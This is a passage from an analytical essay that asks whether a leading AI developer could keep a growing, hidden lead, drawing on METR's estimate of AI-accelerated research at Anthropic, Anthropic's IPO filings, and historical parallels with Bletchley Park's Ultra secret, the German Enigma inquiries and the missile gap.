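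The main measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

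This is the best evidence available, but it is shaky. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the recent figures. It also treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust its judgement on the 80%.

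The conclusion changed the views of people who had expected less. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the doubling threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had said in the safety document for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both can be true, because one judgement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

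An earlier speedup shows why it is risky to read too much into any bend in a graph. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training idea had made progress faster, and it spread through the industry. METR considered whether a similar idea, new data or hiring could explain the recent acceleration, and thought that such factors might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted.

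### From a faster company to a growing lead

All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so an outsider cannot use them to work out the model's *m*, which compares Anthropic with a rival today.

Rivals are probably speeding up as well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The ratio of the two, 1.36, would be a convenient estimate of *m*, but METR offers other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. OpenAI's internal scores, released in November, show a similar pattern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little change in the first stage of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Toby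 Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI trends, suspects that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement.

METR's numbers allow a rough guess at *b* under some strong assumptions. Suppose two developers are on the same path, one slightly ahead, and each one's research speed depends only on how good its own models are. On METR's central figures, AI added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the old pace during a year in which models made about 23 months' worth of progress at that pace. Each month's worth of progress therefore added about 0.03, so a developer one month ahead would work about 3% faster. The table repeats the calculation for METR's low and high figures, still attributing 80% of the speedup to AI. Its last column shows how long followers must take to close half of a gap by catch-up alone for the lead to grow.

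| Pace relative to earlier | Added by AI | Progress in the year, in months at the old pace | *b* | The lead grows if catch-up halves a gap in more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 16 | 0.015 | 45 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 23 | 0.03 | 22 months |
| 3 | 1.6 | 36 | 0.044 | 16 months |

The average may hide a recent rise. If all of AI's contribution at the central estimate had come in the last six months, *b* would be about 0.06 and the condition would be 11 months. The value of *b* could also rise further. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

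A lead that is shrinking today would start to grow if *b* rose past *k*. The timing matters because the later this happens, the less of the lead is left. Secrecy helps keep *b* high, because a rival's researchers can use a model that the leader sells but not one that it hides.

### How fast do followers catch up?

Nobody has measured *k* directly. The usual evidence is how far other models lag behind the best ones, and by that measure they catch up quickly. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In mid-2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that one leaderboard placed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost.

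No single company held the top for long, either. Epoch AI's table of record scores by models that do not reason at length shows seven records set between May 2024 and February 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Anthropic, Google twice and OpenAI again. Each lasted about seven weeks on average. Many of the gains were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Google's September model by 1.6 points, but its own score was uncertain by more than 4 points either way. The order of the leaders may have been partly noise, which suggests that they were close.

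A short lag is weaker evidence for a high *k* than it looks, because the lead in the first version of the model settles at (*m* − 1)/*k*, which also depends on *m*. A three-month lag fits a leader that works 30% faster and a follower that closes 10% of the gap each month, but it fits 45% and 15% equally well. It would also fit a leader and a follower of equal speed whose gap has not had time to change. Telling these cases apart would require measuring how quickly a gap closes after a disturbance, such as a sudden breakthrough.

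Lags between released models are also an unreliable measure of a hidden lead. Anthropic held its model Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a rival had released an equally good model on the same day in June, it would have looked level with Anthropic but been about four months behind. The lag can also overstate a lead if the developer that seems behind is holding back models of its own. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well "have things privately that are really, really good".

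Mowshowitz similarly notes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its safety document for Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of those models between July and October, which outsiders did not know until METR's work.

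Hiding a model probably slows catch-up as well as concealing the gap. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a stronger one. It said they had used thousands of accounts to have millions of exchanges with Claude, which they could not have done if only Anthropic's staff could use the model. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar reason for the redactions in METR's report, saying in a statement that explaining the speedup might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a claim about *k*, and the company also had commercial reasons for making it.

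### What a pause costs

The loss from holding back depends on whether leads compound. Letting a convoy sail into danger to protect Ultra meant losing ships that day, but it did not slow Bletchley's work the next day. An AI developer that pauses for a month may lose one month of its lead or much more.

Anthropic is now running a small version of this experiment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei delayed the start of training for the company's next base model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. In the rough model above, a two-week wait means researchers work with AI that is half a month older than it could be, which slows them by about 1.4% at *b* = 0.03 and about 9% at *b* = 0.2.

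Whether the ground lost in a pause comes back also depends on which of *k* and *b* is larger. If *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.03, half of it comes back within about ten months, because a smaller lead also gives followers less to copy. If *b* is larger than *k*, the loss keeps growing. A developer that believed *b* was larger would resist every pause, and one that agreed to pauses while privately believing this would be giving up a lot. Amodei has written that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, which fits either case. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders cannot verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date.

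### What each side would need to show

People who expect leads to compound have to show that a lead itself helps a developer pull further ahead faster than rivals can copy it, not just that one company is accelerating. Strong evidence would be internal scores from at least two developers, measured on the same scale for a year or more, that showed the gap in months widening while neither gained an advantage in money or chips. METR's access to Anthropic could supply one set of scores, but an evaluator would need the same access to OpenAI or Google to supply the other. The perplexity scores that OpenAI published might help if other developers published theirs, though Mowshowitz warns that differences in data and in how models split up text make scores from different companies hard to compare.

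The public record supports people who expect leads to fade, but it comes from years when the leading companies sold nearly everything they built and AI did little of their research. These people would have to show either that followers still close gaps when the best models stay in-house, or that *b* stays low because chips, experiments and human review limit research however good the AI becomes. Good evidence for a low *b* would be a developer whose staff became much more productive while its models kept improving at the old pace. By METR's reading, Anthropic did not fit that description in October 2026, but METR could not say the same of any of Anthropic's rivals.

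## Can a lead that needs data centres and customers escape notice?

Bletchley Park sold nothing and had no shareholders, so the Germans could not have found it by reading company accounts. A leading AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, electricity to run them, and customers or investors to pay for both. People who doubt that an AI lead can stay hidden start from this difference. They argue that better models need more computing, which costs money and takes up land, and that outsiders can easily tell who is ahead because this growth is visible to suppliers, to regulators and in satellite images.

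Rivals can learn a great deal about what a developer spends and builds, but working out how good its models are from this is much harder.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it could sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and the November amendments are the most detailed public record of a single developer's inputs.

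Chip purchases are the easiest to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the supplier, hardware and length of each deal named in the filing and puts their total value between $782 billion and $807 billion. On 10 November Anthropic put its total purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In September Reuters had reported at least $518 billion, based on a confidential draft. The figures differ partly because they count different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

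A supplier's disclosures can reveal a buyer's spending even when the buyer says nothing. In May 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, filed a prospectus. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) disclosed that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and that SpaceX's next model, Grok 5, was in training at one of its sites. Such disclosures are incomplete. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger totals.

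Some suppliers probably know more than they disclose in their filings. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power and also compete with it, whereas Bletchley did not rely on Germany for its Bombes. A cloud company can measure how heavily its chips are used even if its contract forbids it to look at what they are computing.

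Electricity and buildings are also hard to hide. Nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so analysts at Epoch AI estimate a data centre's power by counting its cooling units in satellite photographs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A site that can cool one gigawatt can therefore run roughly 700,000 of them. Grid connections and generators leave further traces. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had reached an agreement in September for $3.4 billion of gas-fired generators.

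A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers or training a secret model. A large training run can make power demand swing as thousands of chips start and stop together, so a grid operator might be able to tell that training was under way, but not whether the model was any good.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much computing could go towards a hidden lead. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free use of Claude at no more than $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. Work on a hidden lead would be funded from that remainder, but Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that resource.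 The $5.93 billion figure also does not show how much went on failed experiments.

Revenue mostly reflects models already on sale. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak) reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. The company's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. A company with a far better model in the laboratory could have had the same disappointing quarter. Anthropic also bought about $5 billion of short-term computing in that quarter, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The purchase shows that Anthropic was short of capacity, but not whether customers or researchers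 needed it, since both draw on the same pool.

A company has to advertise for specialists, so its job adverts show which fields it is building up. Its total headcount is less revealing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, fewer than Bletchley had at the start of 1944, and that figure leaves out the thousands of AI agents that work on its research.

Anthropic was less specific about the models it had not released. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company's risk factors ran to more than 90 pages. In them, Anthropic told investors that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release and that it might fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. Investors could infer that Anthropic might hold models back, but not how good those models were. Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten days after the amendment of 10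 November.

Even the financial record arrived late. Anthropic first submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), the company left the figures in its table of contractual obligations blank in five confidential amendments and the public filing, then filled them in on 2 November.

### Why spending does not fix capability

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still the stronger model, because OpenAI had learned to get more out of the later stage of training, in which a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. A rival who judged the two models by the size of their training runs would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

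This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI doesn't publish such figures. It covers the training of one model, not OpenAI's total research spending, which was rising. The researchers also expected GPT-6 to use more computing power again. They found only a loose link between spending and capability, which doesn't show that spending is unimportant.

As a rough model, what a developer gets out of training depends on the product of two quantities,

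*E* = *C* × *A*,

where *C* is the amount of computing and *A* is how much the developer's methods get out of each unit of it. Outsiders can estimate *C* from chips and buildings. They see very little of *A*.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead gets 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, as much from each chip. An analyst who underestimates a rival's chips by a sixth misses a factor of 1.2 in *C*, equal to about two months of progress in methods, but one who counts every chip correctly and assumes the rival's methods are no better than average could be wrong by a year.

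A gain from a new training method may leave no outside trace, because the method is a change to software that the company can run with its existing chips, buildings and staff. The company's electricity bill stays the same, or might fall if the method lets it reach its target sooner.

Some evidence of a lead comes out once the model goes on sale. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a typical task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, but this is less useful evidence than its prices, because better methods, higher demand and fuller use of the chips would all raise the figure.

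An unreleased model can also become known by accident. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, as Mills notes, and the victim of a break-in may notice it.

Developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods, so a company with very little computing power is unlikely to have a large secret lead. But figures on computing power cannot show which of the few companies with a great deal of it is ahead.

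### Size and secrecy at Bletchley

A large project can stay secret. Bletchley employed thousands of people, and the Germans never identified what they were doing. In November 1940 a German aircraft dropped several bombs on the grounds, but it was probably aiming at the railway. From the outside, Bletchley looked like the many other country houses that the government had taken over in wartime Britain, with guards at the gate and staff who would not discuss their work.

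AI developers can't blend in like this, because everyone knows what their data centres are for. But outsiders may not know how well the work inside is going. The Germans, by contrast, could see the results of Ultra, in sunk ships and convoys that were not where they expected, but had to work out the cause.

### The German inquiries into Enigma

The Germans investigated Enigma's security several times. R. A. Ratcliff describes the inquiries in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006), as does Ralph Erskine in a 2001 essay on what the Germans knew about the machine's security.

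The earliest warning came after the invasion of Poland, when the Germans found signs that the Poles had read some Enigma messages before the war. But the Germans had already added to the set of wheels that operators chose from, and in May 1940 they changed how operators indicated their settings, so they could treat the discovery as a past problem.

The German navy investigated Enigma's security most often. In June 1941 British warships caught one German supply ship after another in the Atlantic, most of them from a group of eight supporting the battleship *Bismarck* and other warships. The Admiralty had decided to spare two of the eight so that the losses would look less suspicious, but British ships came across both by chance. Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, head of the German navy's communications service, looked into the losses and concluded that Enigma was secure. German investigators preferred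 to attribute such losses to British patrols, spies in the French ports, and direction finding, in which several stations take bearings on a ship's radio signals to locate it.

That August the British captured a submarine, U-570. Maertens accepted that they might read messages for a time if its crew had failed to destroy the key lists, but he thought that unlikely and expected any captured lists to run out soon.

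Late in September three U-boats arranged by radio to meet at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands, and a British submarine turned up there. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that the submarine could not have come to such a place by chance, and that either the cipher was compromised or somebody had talked. Maertens investigated and again concluded that Enigma had not been compromised.

Bletchley had been reading the U-boats' messages again since December 1942, and early in 1943 the Germans had much better evidence of this. Their codebreakers were reading reports in which the Admiralty told its convoys where it thought the U-boats were. Dönitz's staff compared these reports with the boats' real positions. They concluded that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the British could have got the positions from aircraft radar and from what they deduced afterwards.

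The radar explanation was persuasive because it was partly true. The Allies had a new short-wave radar that helped aircraft find submarines and that the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect. In February 1943 the Germans recovered a set from a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. Radar could not explain everything, but nobody could say exactly how much was due to it.

In August 1943 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, passed on an explicit warning from Switzerland that the Allies had been reading the orders to U-boats at sea for months. The Abwehr credited the information to a Swiss American who worked in the US Navy Department. Ludwig Stummel, who had taken over from Maertens, ordered an investigation and ruled out continuous reading. Around the same time, the German navy believed a captured British airman who claimed that aircraft were homing in on faint emissions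 from the U-boats' warning receivers, and it told crews to switch the receivers off.

Many Germans blamed Italian traitors when the Allies sank Rommel's supply ships in the Mediterranean. This explanation was convenient because it put the fault outside the German forces.

The investigators also had a mathematical reason to trust the machine. To try all of Enigma's 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings before the key changed, an enemy would have to test nearly two million billion a second, which was impossible. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to an enemy who tried every setting one at a time. The Bombe searched only about a million wheel settings. Similarly, a padlock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most a hundred tries.

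German cryptographers knew that Enigma had weaknesses. In 1944 a young naval officer, Hans-Joachim Frowein, worked out how to solve the four-wheel machine with a crib of 25 letters and many punched cards. The navy responded by tightening a rule about which wheels operators could put in the fastest position. It does not seem to have reviewed the earlier incidents to see whether the Allies had thought of a similar method.

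The people who ran the naval inquiries missed the break in Enigma partly because they also ran the ciphers and would have had to report their own failure. The army, navy and air force also had separate cipher offices, and Ratcliff argues that this kept anyone from comparing all the suspicious incidents. Each incident had a plausible explanation on its own. German codebreakers read many Allied messages too, but they found no mention of broken Enigma traffic because the Allies sent Ultra in separate ciphers and disguised it everywhere else.

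### Would an AI rival make the same mistake?

The German investigators believed that nobody could read Enigma regularly, so almost any other explanation seemed more likely to them. AI developers, by contrast, know that their rivals are trying to build better models, because they are doing the same. Since the Riemann proof and the Axios report, they have also known that strong unreleased models exist. A cover story can therefore hide at most the size of a lead and what it consists of.

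Rivals could still make familiar mistakes on those two questions. A company might calculate that a competitor has only 20% more computing power and conclude that the competitor cannot be far ahead. This repeats the mistake about the number of keys. The arithmetic is sound if both companies use equally good methods, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the competitor has found a shortcut.

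A competitor's successes are also easy to explain away one at a time. A high benchmark score may mean that the questions were in the training data, an impressive proof may be the best of a thousand attempts, and a bold claim may be meant for investors. Each explanation is sometimes right, as radar was. But an analyst who always accepts the first plausible one will never conclude that a rival has a large lead. It is better to ask how likely the whole series of surprises would be if the two companies were level.

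Companies may also be reluctant to conclude that a rival has pulled ahead. A research director who is asked that question is judging their own team's performance, much as Maertens was. But AI companies face checks that the German navy didn't. Customers compare released models every day and switch to better ones, and employees move between companies. I think a large AI lead is unlikely to go unsuspected for four years, but rivals could easily fail to measure a lead of several months, because the evidence from released models arrives too late.

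### The missile gap

Rivals who know a secret exists can also greatly overestimate it. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November a committee of experts warned President Eisenhower of the danger. American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might deploy several hundred missiles as early as 1959 if they made a crash effort, and thousands in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

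The missile gap did not exist. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 lowered the estimated Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg later said the Soviets had four missiles, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. He had spent years as an analyst at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, working on studies that assumed the Soviets were ahead.

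The analysts had good evidence that the Soviets could build long-range missiles, and they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. They had much less evidence about how many the Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force had an incentive to believe him because it wanted more missiles of its own.

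Estimating a rival's AI from its data centres has the same weakness. A state could see an enormous new site, assume that its owner was using it as well as possible, and infer a model that does not exist. The owner might welcome the mistake, since a company selling shares at a valuation of around a trillion dollars, as Anthropic was in November, gains little by persuading people that its unreleased models are ordinary.

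Overestimating a rival can do as much harm as complacency. The United States sped up its missile programme partly to close a gap that did not exist. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger in the race for advanced AI is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He adds that a state which believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first. It might feel this even if it had overestimated the rival's progress.

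American satellites first returned photographs from orbit in August 1960. They did much to end the belief in a missile gap because analysts could count launch sites in the photographs. Analysts can count data centres in the same way, but the count shows only the inputs to AI development.

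## Can several competing firms keep a secret as one agency did?

The people who build a hidden model know how good it is, which satellites can't show, and some of them may work for a competitor next year. Ultra was also exposed to leaks. Polish, French, British and American services all shared the secret, and one of Bletchley's own translators gave decrypts to the Soviet Union, so it is too simple to contrast AI firms with a single agency that never talked.

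### Who else knew about Ultra

The work on Enigma was shared before Britain joined it. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher office, sold documents about the machine to French intelligence, and in December 1932 the French officer Gustave Bertrand passed them to the Poles. The Poles used the documents to break Enigma but didn't tell Bertrand for six and a half years.

After France fell in 1940, Bertrand ran a secret station in the unoccupied south, where Polish codebreakers worked until the Germans occupied the south too in November 1942. The Germans then caught several people who could have revealed Ultra. In 1943 they arrested Schmidt and captured Gwido Langer, who had run the Polish Cipher Bureau, and Maksymilian Ciężki, the head of its German section. Langer admitted that the Poles had solved some messages before the war but claimed that later changes to the machine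 had defeated them, which was what the Germans already believed. In January 1944 the Germans caught Bertrand in Paris. He pretended to agree to work for them, went into hiding, and reached England four days before the Normandy landings.

The Americans bargained for access to Britain's work on Enigma. In August 1940, while the United States was still neutral, an American general in London proposed sharing codebreaking results, according to the NSA. When the first American codebreakers visited Bletchley in early 1941, the British refused to discuss Enigma. According to another NSA history, the British relented after the visitors handed over a replica of the machine that solved Purple, Japan's diplomatic cipher.

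Even then the British kept control of Enigma. In late 1942 the US War Department began pressing for full access to the decrypts and the means of producing them. Robert Benson calls this the "ENIGMA crisis" in *The Army-British COMINT Agreements of 1943*, a chapter of his official history. It ended in May 1943 with an agreement to exchange staff and follow joint rules for handling the material. The British had hesitated partly because they thought the Americans were amateurs and partly, according to Defense Media Network, because of Herbert Yardley, who had run America's codebreaking bureau until the government closed it in 1929. Two years later he published a book about its work, including its success against Japanese codes, and no American law made that a crime.

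Britain also sent the Soviet Union intelligence from Enigma but disguised its origin. In an April 1941 telegram quoted by the International Churchill Society (2013), Churchill warned Stalin about the movements of German armoured divisions and credited the news to "a trusted agent".

John Cairncross, who translated decrypts at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, gave some of them to the Soviets. He hid papers that were due for destruction in his trousers and smuggled them out. They included messages from Tunny, a cipher of the Fish family that senior German commanders used. NSA's *History Today* (2015) judges that his material most likely helped the Soviets prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. It was more detailed than what Churchill shared through official channels, which Stalin trusted less than secret ones. According to EBSCO's *John Cairncross*, he wrote in his own defence, in an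 account published after his death, that he had tried to stop spying but resumed when he found that Britain was still keeping decrypts from its ally. The NSA found no evidence that British intelligence knew about his spying at the time.

### Why the secret held

Locks did little to keep Bletchley's secret. According to the blogger SIGINT Historian (2022), the cupboards for secret papers were so poor that some locked doors still opened far enough to let a hand in, and there were many cases of carelessness among the staff.

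The law was more important. Each recruit signed an undertaking under the Official Secrets Acts, and even lesser offences carried up to two years in prison. In memories published by Bletchley Park, a former clerk recalls going in alone to face a severe official. Clerks also knew very little, and Cairncross said he never met some of the important people in his own hut. A defence minister confirmed in Parliament that the undertakings still applied after Winterbotham had published his book (Hansard, 1974). Until 1978, former staff could not say that they had worked on enemy messages, and even then they could not say how the messages had been read (Hansard, 1978).

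Bletchley's staff also had nowhere else to take what they knew, because no rival firm was trying to hire its mathematicians to do the same work for much higher pay.

None of this stopped Cairncross from passing decrypts to the Soviets. Ultra stayed secret from Germany because the Soviets were fighting the Germans too, and would have lost the decrypts if Germany had changed its ciphers. They therefore had as much reason as Bletchley to keep the secret. Their security was poor, so they might still have given it away by accident, and the Allies were lucky that they didn't.

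An AI company would not be as lucky if its secret reached a competitor. The competitor might well keep the method from everyone else, just as the Soviets kept the decrypts from Germany, but the company was trying to hide it from that competitor.

### How AI secrets get out

**Staff.** California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so an engineer can leave one AI company on Friday and join another on Monday. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Copying files is illegal and can be detected, but a researcher who remembers which of fifty experiments worked can take that knowledge to a rival without copying anything. In Situational Awareness (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people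 had access to the most important secrets, that they chattered at San Francisco parties, and that a foreign laboratory could recruit any of them for $100 million. A year later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size, which Meta disputed.

A company that sells shares must not mislead buyers about matters that affect the price. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress, which Bletchley would never have had to do. Staff also talk to reporters, as they did to Axios that month. Rivals can learn from both kinds of disclosure that a lead may exist, but they learn hardly anything they could copy.

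California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Competitors don't receive these summaries, so a company can comply and still hide its methods from other firms, but it can't lawfully hide those risks from the state.

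In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The stolen files described the chips and systems in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors said that, starting in 2022, he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He still worked at Google in December 2023.

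In the February 2026 case mentioned above, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, according to Axios.

A firm can lose its secret without a leak if a rival discovers it independently. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method to itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and published its method. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on having "independently found some of the core ideas". OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers, so the discovery may not have been fully independent.

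Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. They told almost no one, and GCHQ did not acknowledge the work in public until 1997. But American academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977, so GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years even though it kept the secret well.

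### The arithmetic of several holders

Suppose that *n* companies hold the same secret and that each has an independent chance *h* of exposing it in any month. The secret survives the month only if all of them keep it, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. Over *t* months the probability is

(1 − *h*)^(*nt*).

| Holders | Still secret after a year, *h* = 1% | Average months to exposure | Still secret after a year, *h* = 3% | Average months to exposure |
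|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100 | 69% | 33 |
| 3 | 70% | 34 | 33% | 11 |
| 5 | 55% | 20 | 16% | 7 |

Nobody has measured *h* for an AI company, but Ultra gives a rough idea of its value under good secrecy. If four services had each had a 1% monthly chance of exposing Ultra to the Germans, the secret would have had a 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%, chance of lasting five years. Either the true monthly chance was well below 1% or the Allies were lucky. Ultra is famous partly because it stayed secret, so an estimate of *h* based on it will tend to be too low.

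The formula applies to a secret that all the holders share, for instance that AI can now find flaws in a certain kind of software. If five firms each hide a different training method, 55% is the chance that none of the five gets out in a year. Each method still has an 89% chance of staying secret, and a leak of one doesn't reveal the other four. Real cases involve both kinds of secret. Several companies shared the secret that they had strong unreleased models, and staff at only two of them were enough to reveal it. Only Anthropic knows how it trained its model, at least until somebody who knows moves to another firm, which would raise *n* to two.

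The assumption that firms leak independently is also doubtful. Five firms that use the same cloud suppliers and hire from the same universities will sometimes lose a secret through the same weakness. Suppose that half of the 1% monthly risk comes from a common cause that exposes all five at once. They then keep the secret for a year with probability 0.995¹² × 0.995⁶⁰, about 70%, which lies between the figures for one holder and for five independent holders.

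The formula also treats every leak as fatal, but Cairncross's leaks to the Soviets did not end Ultra. If only one leak in five reaches the rival who matters, *h* falls from 1% to 0.2%, and five holders are as safe as one was at 1%.

Independent discovery needs a separate term because it doesn't depend on the holders. If outsiders together have a 3% chance each month of finding the method, it has only a 69% chance of staying exclusive for a year, even if every holder stays silent.

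### Nobody decides when to speak

After May 1943, an American general who wanted to use a decrypt had to follow rules the British had agreed to, but no AI company can order another to stay quiet.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a small example. The organisers had asked AI companies not to announce their results until the pupils had been celebrated. OpenAI announced its gold-medal score on 19 July. Google DeepMind had reached the same score and, according to its chief executive, was holding back at the organisers' request. It announced two days later and got much less attention.

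Suppose two firms can each do something the public doesn't know about, and each gains 6 while both keep quiet. If only one announces, it wins the customers and gains 8, while the other gets 2. If both announce, each gets 4. Each firm gains 2 more by announcing, whatever the other does, so both announce and end up with 4 instead of 6. A single agency in charge of both would keep quiet and gain 12 in total.

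Firms that expect to face this choice repeatedly might each stay silent for fear of ending the other's silence. With these payoffs, that works if a gain in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same gain now. But each firm would have to know that the other had something to announce, and competition law makes it risky to ask. The dilemma also disappears if a developer gains more from using its model internally than from selling it. A developer that uses its model to speed up its own research may not care about being first to announce, but a competitor's release still makes its silence less useful, because the public and the competitor's customers then know what is possible.

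Government action can also push firms toward secrecy. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off everyone's access to both. Axios suggested that this might make the best American companies wary of revealing their capabilities. One firm's trouble with the government would then give the others a reason to hide their work, without any agreement among them.

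### Fewer people, or one project

People who think AI secrets can hold have two replies, and they work on different parts of the formula.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, expects that fewer people will need to know a company's secrets as AI does more of the research. He contrasts this with two Google projects that became public in 2018 and that many employees opposed: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner thinks the number who need to know could already be small. Many people may know the basic idea of a breakthrough, but he guesses that only dozens at any one company need the details.

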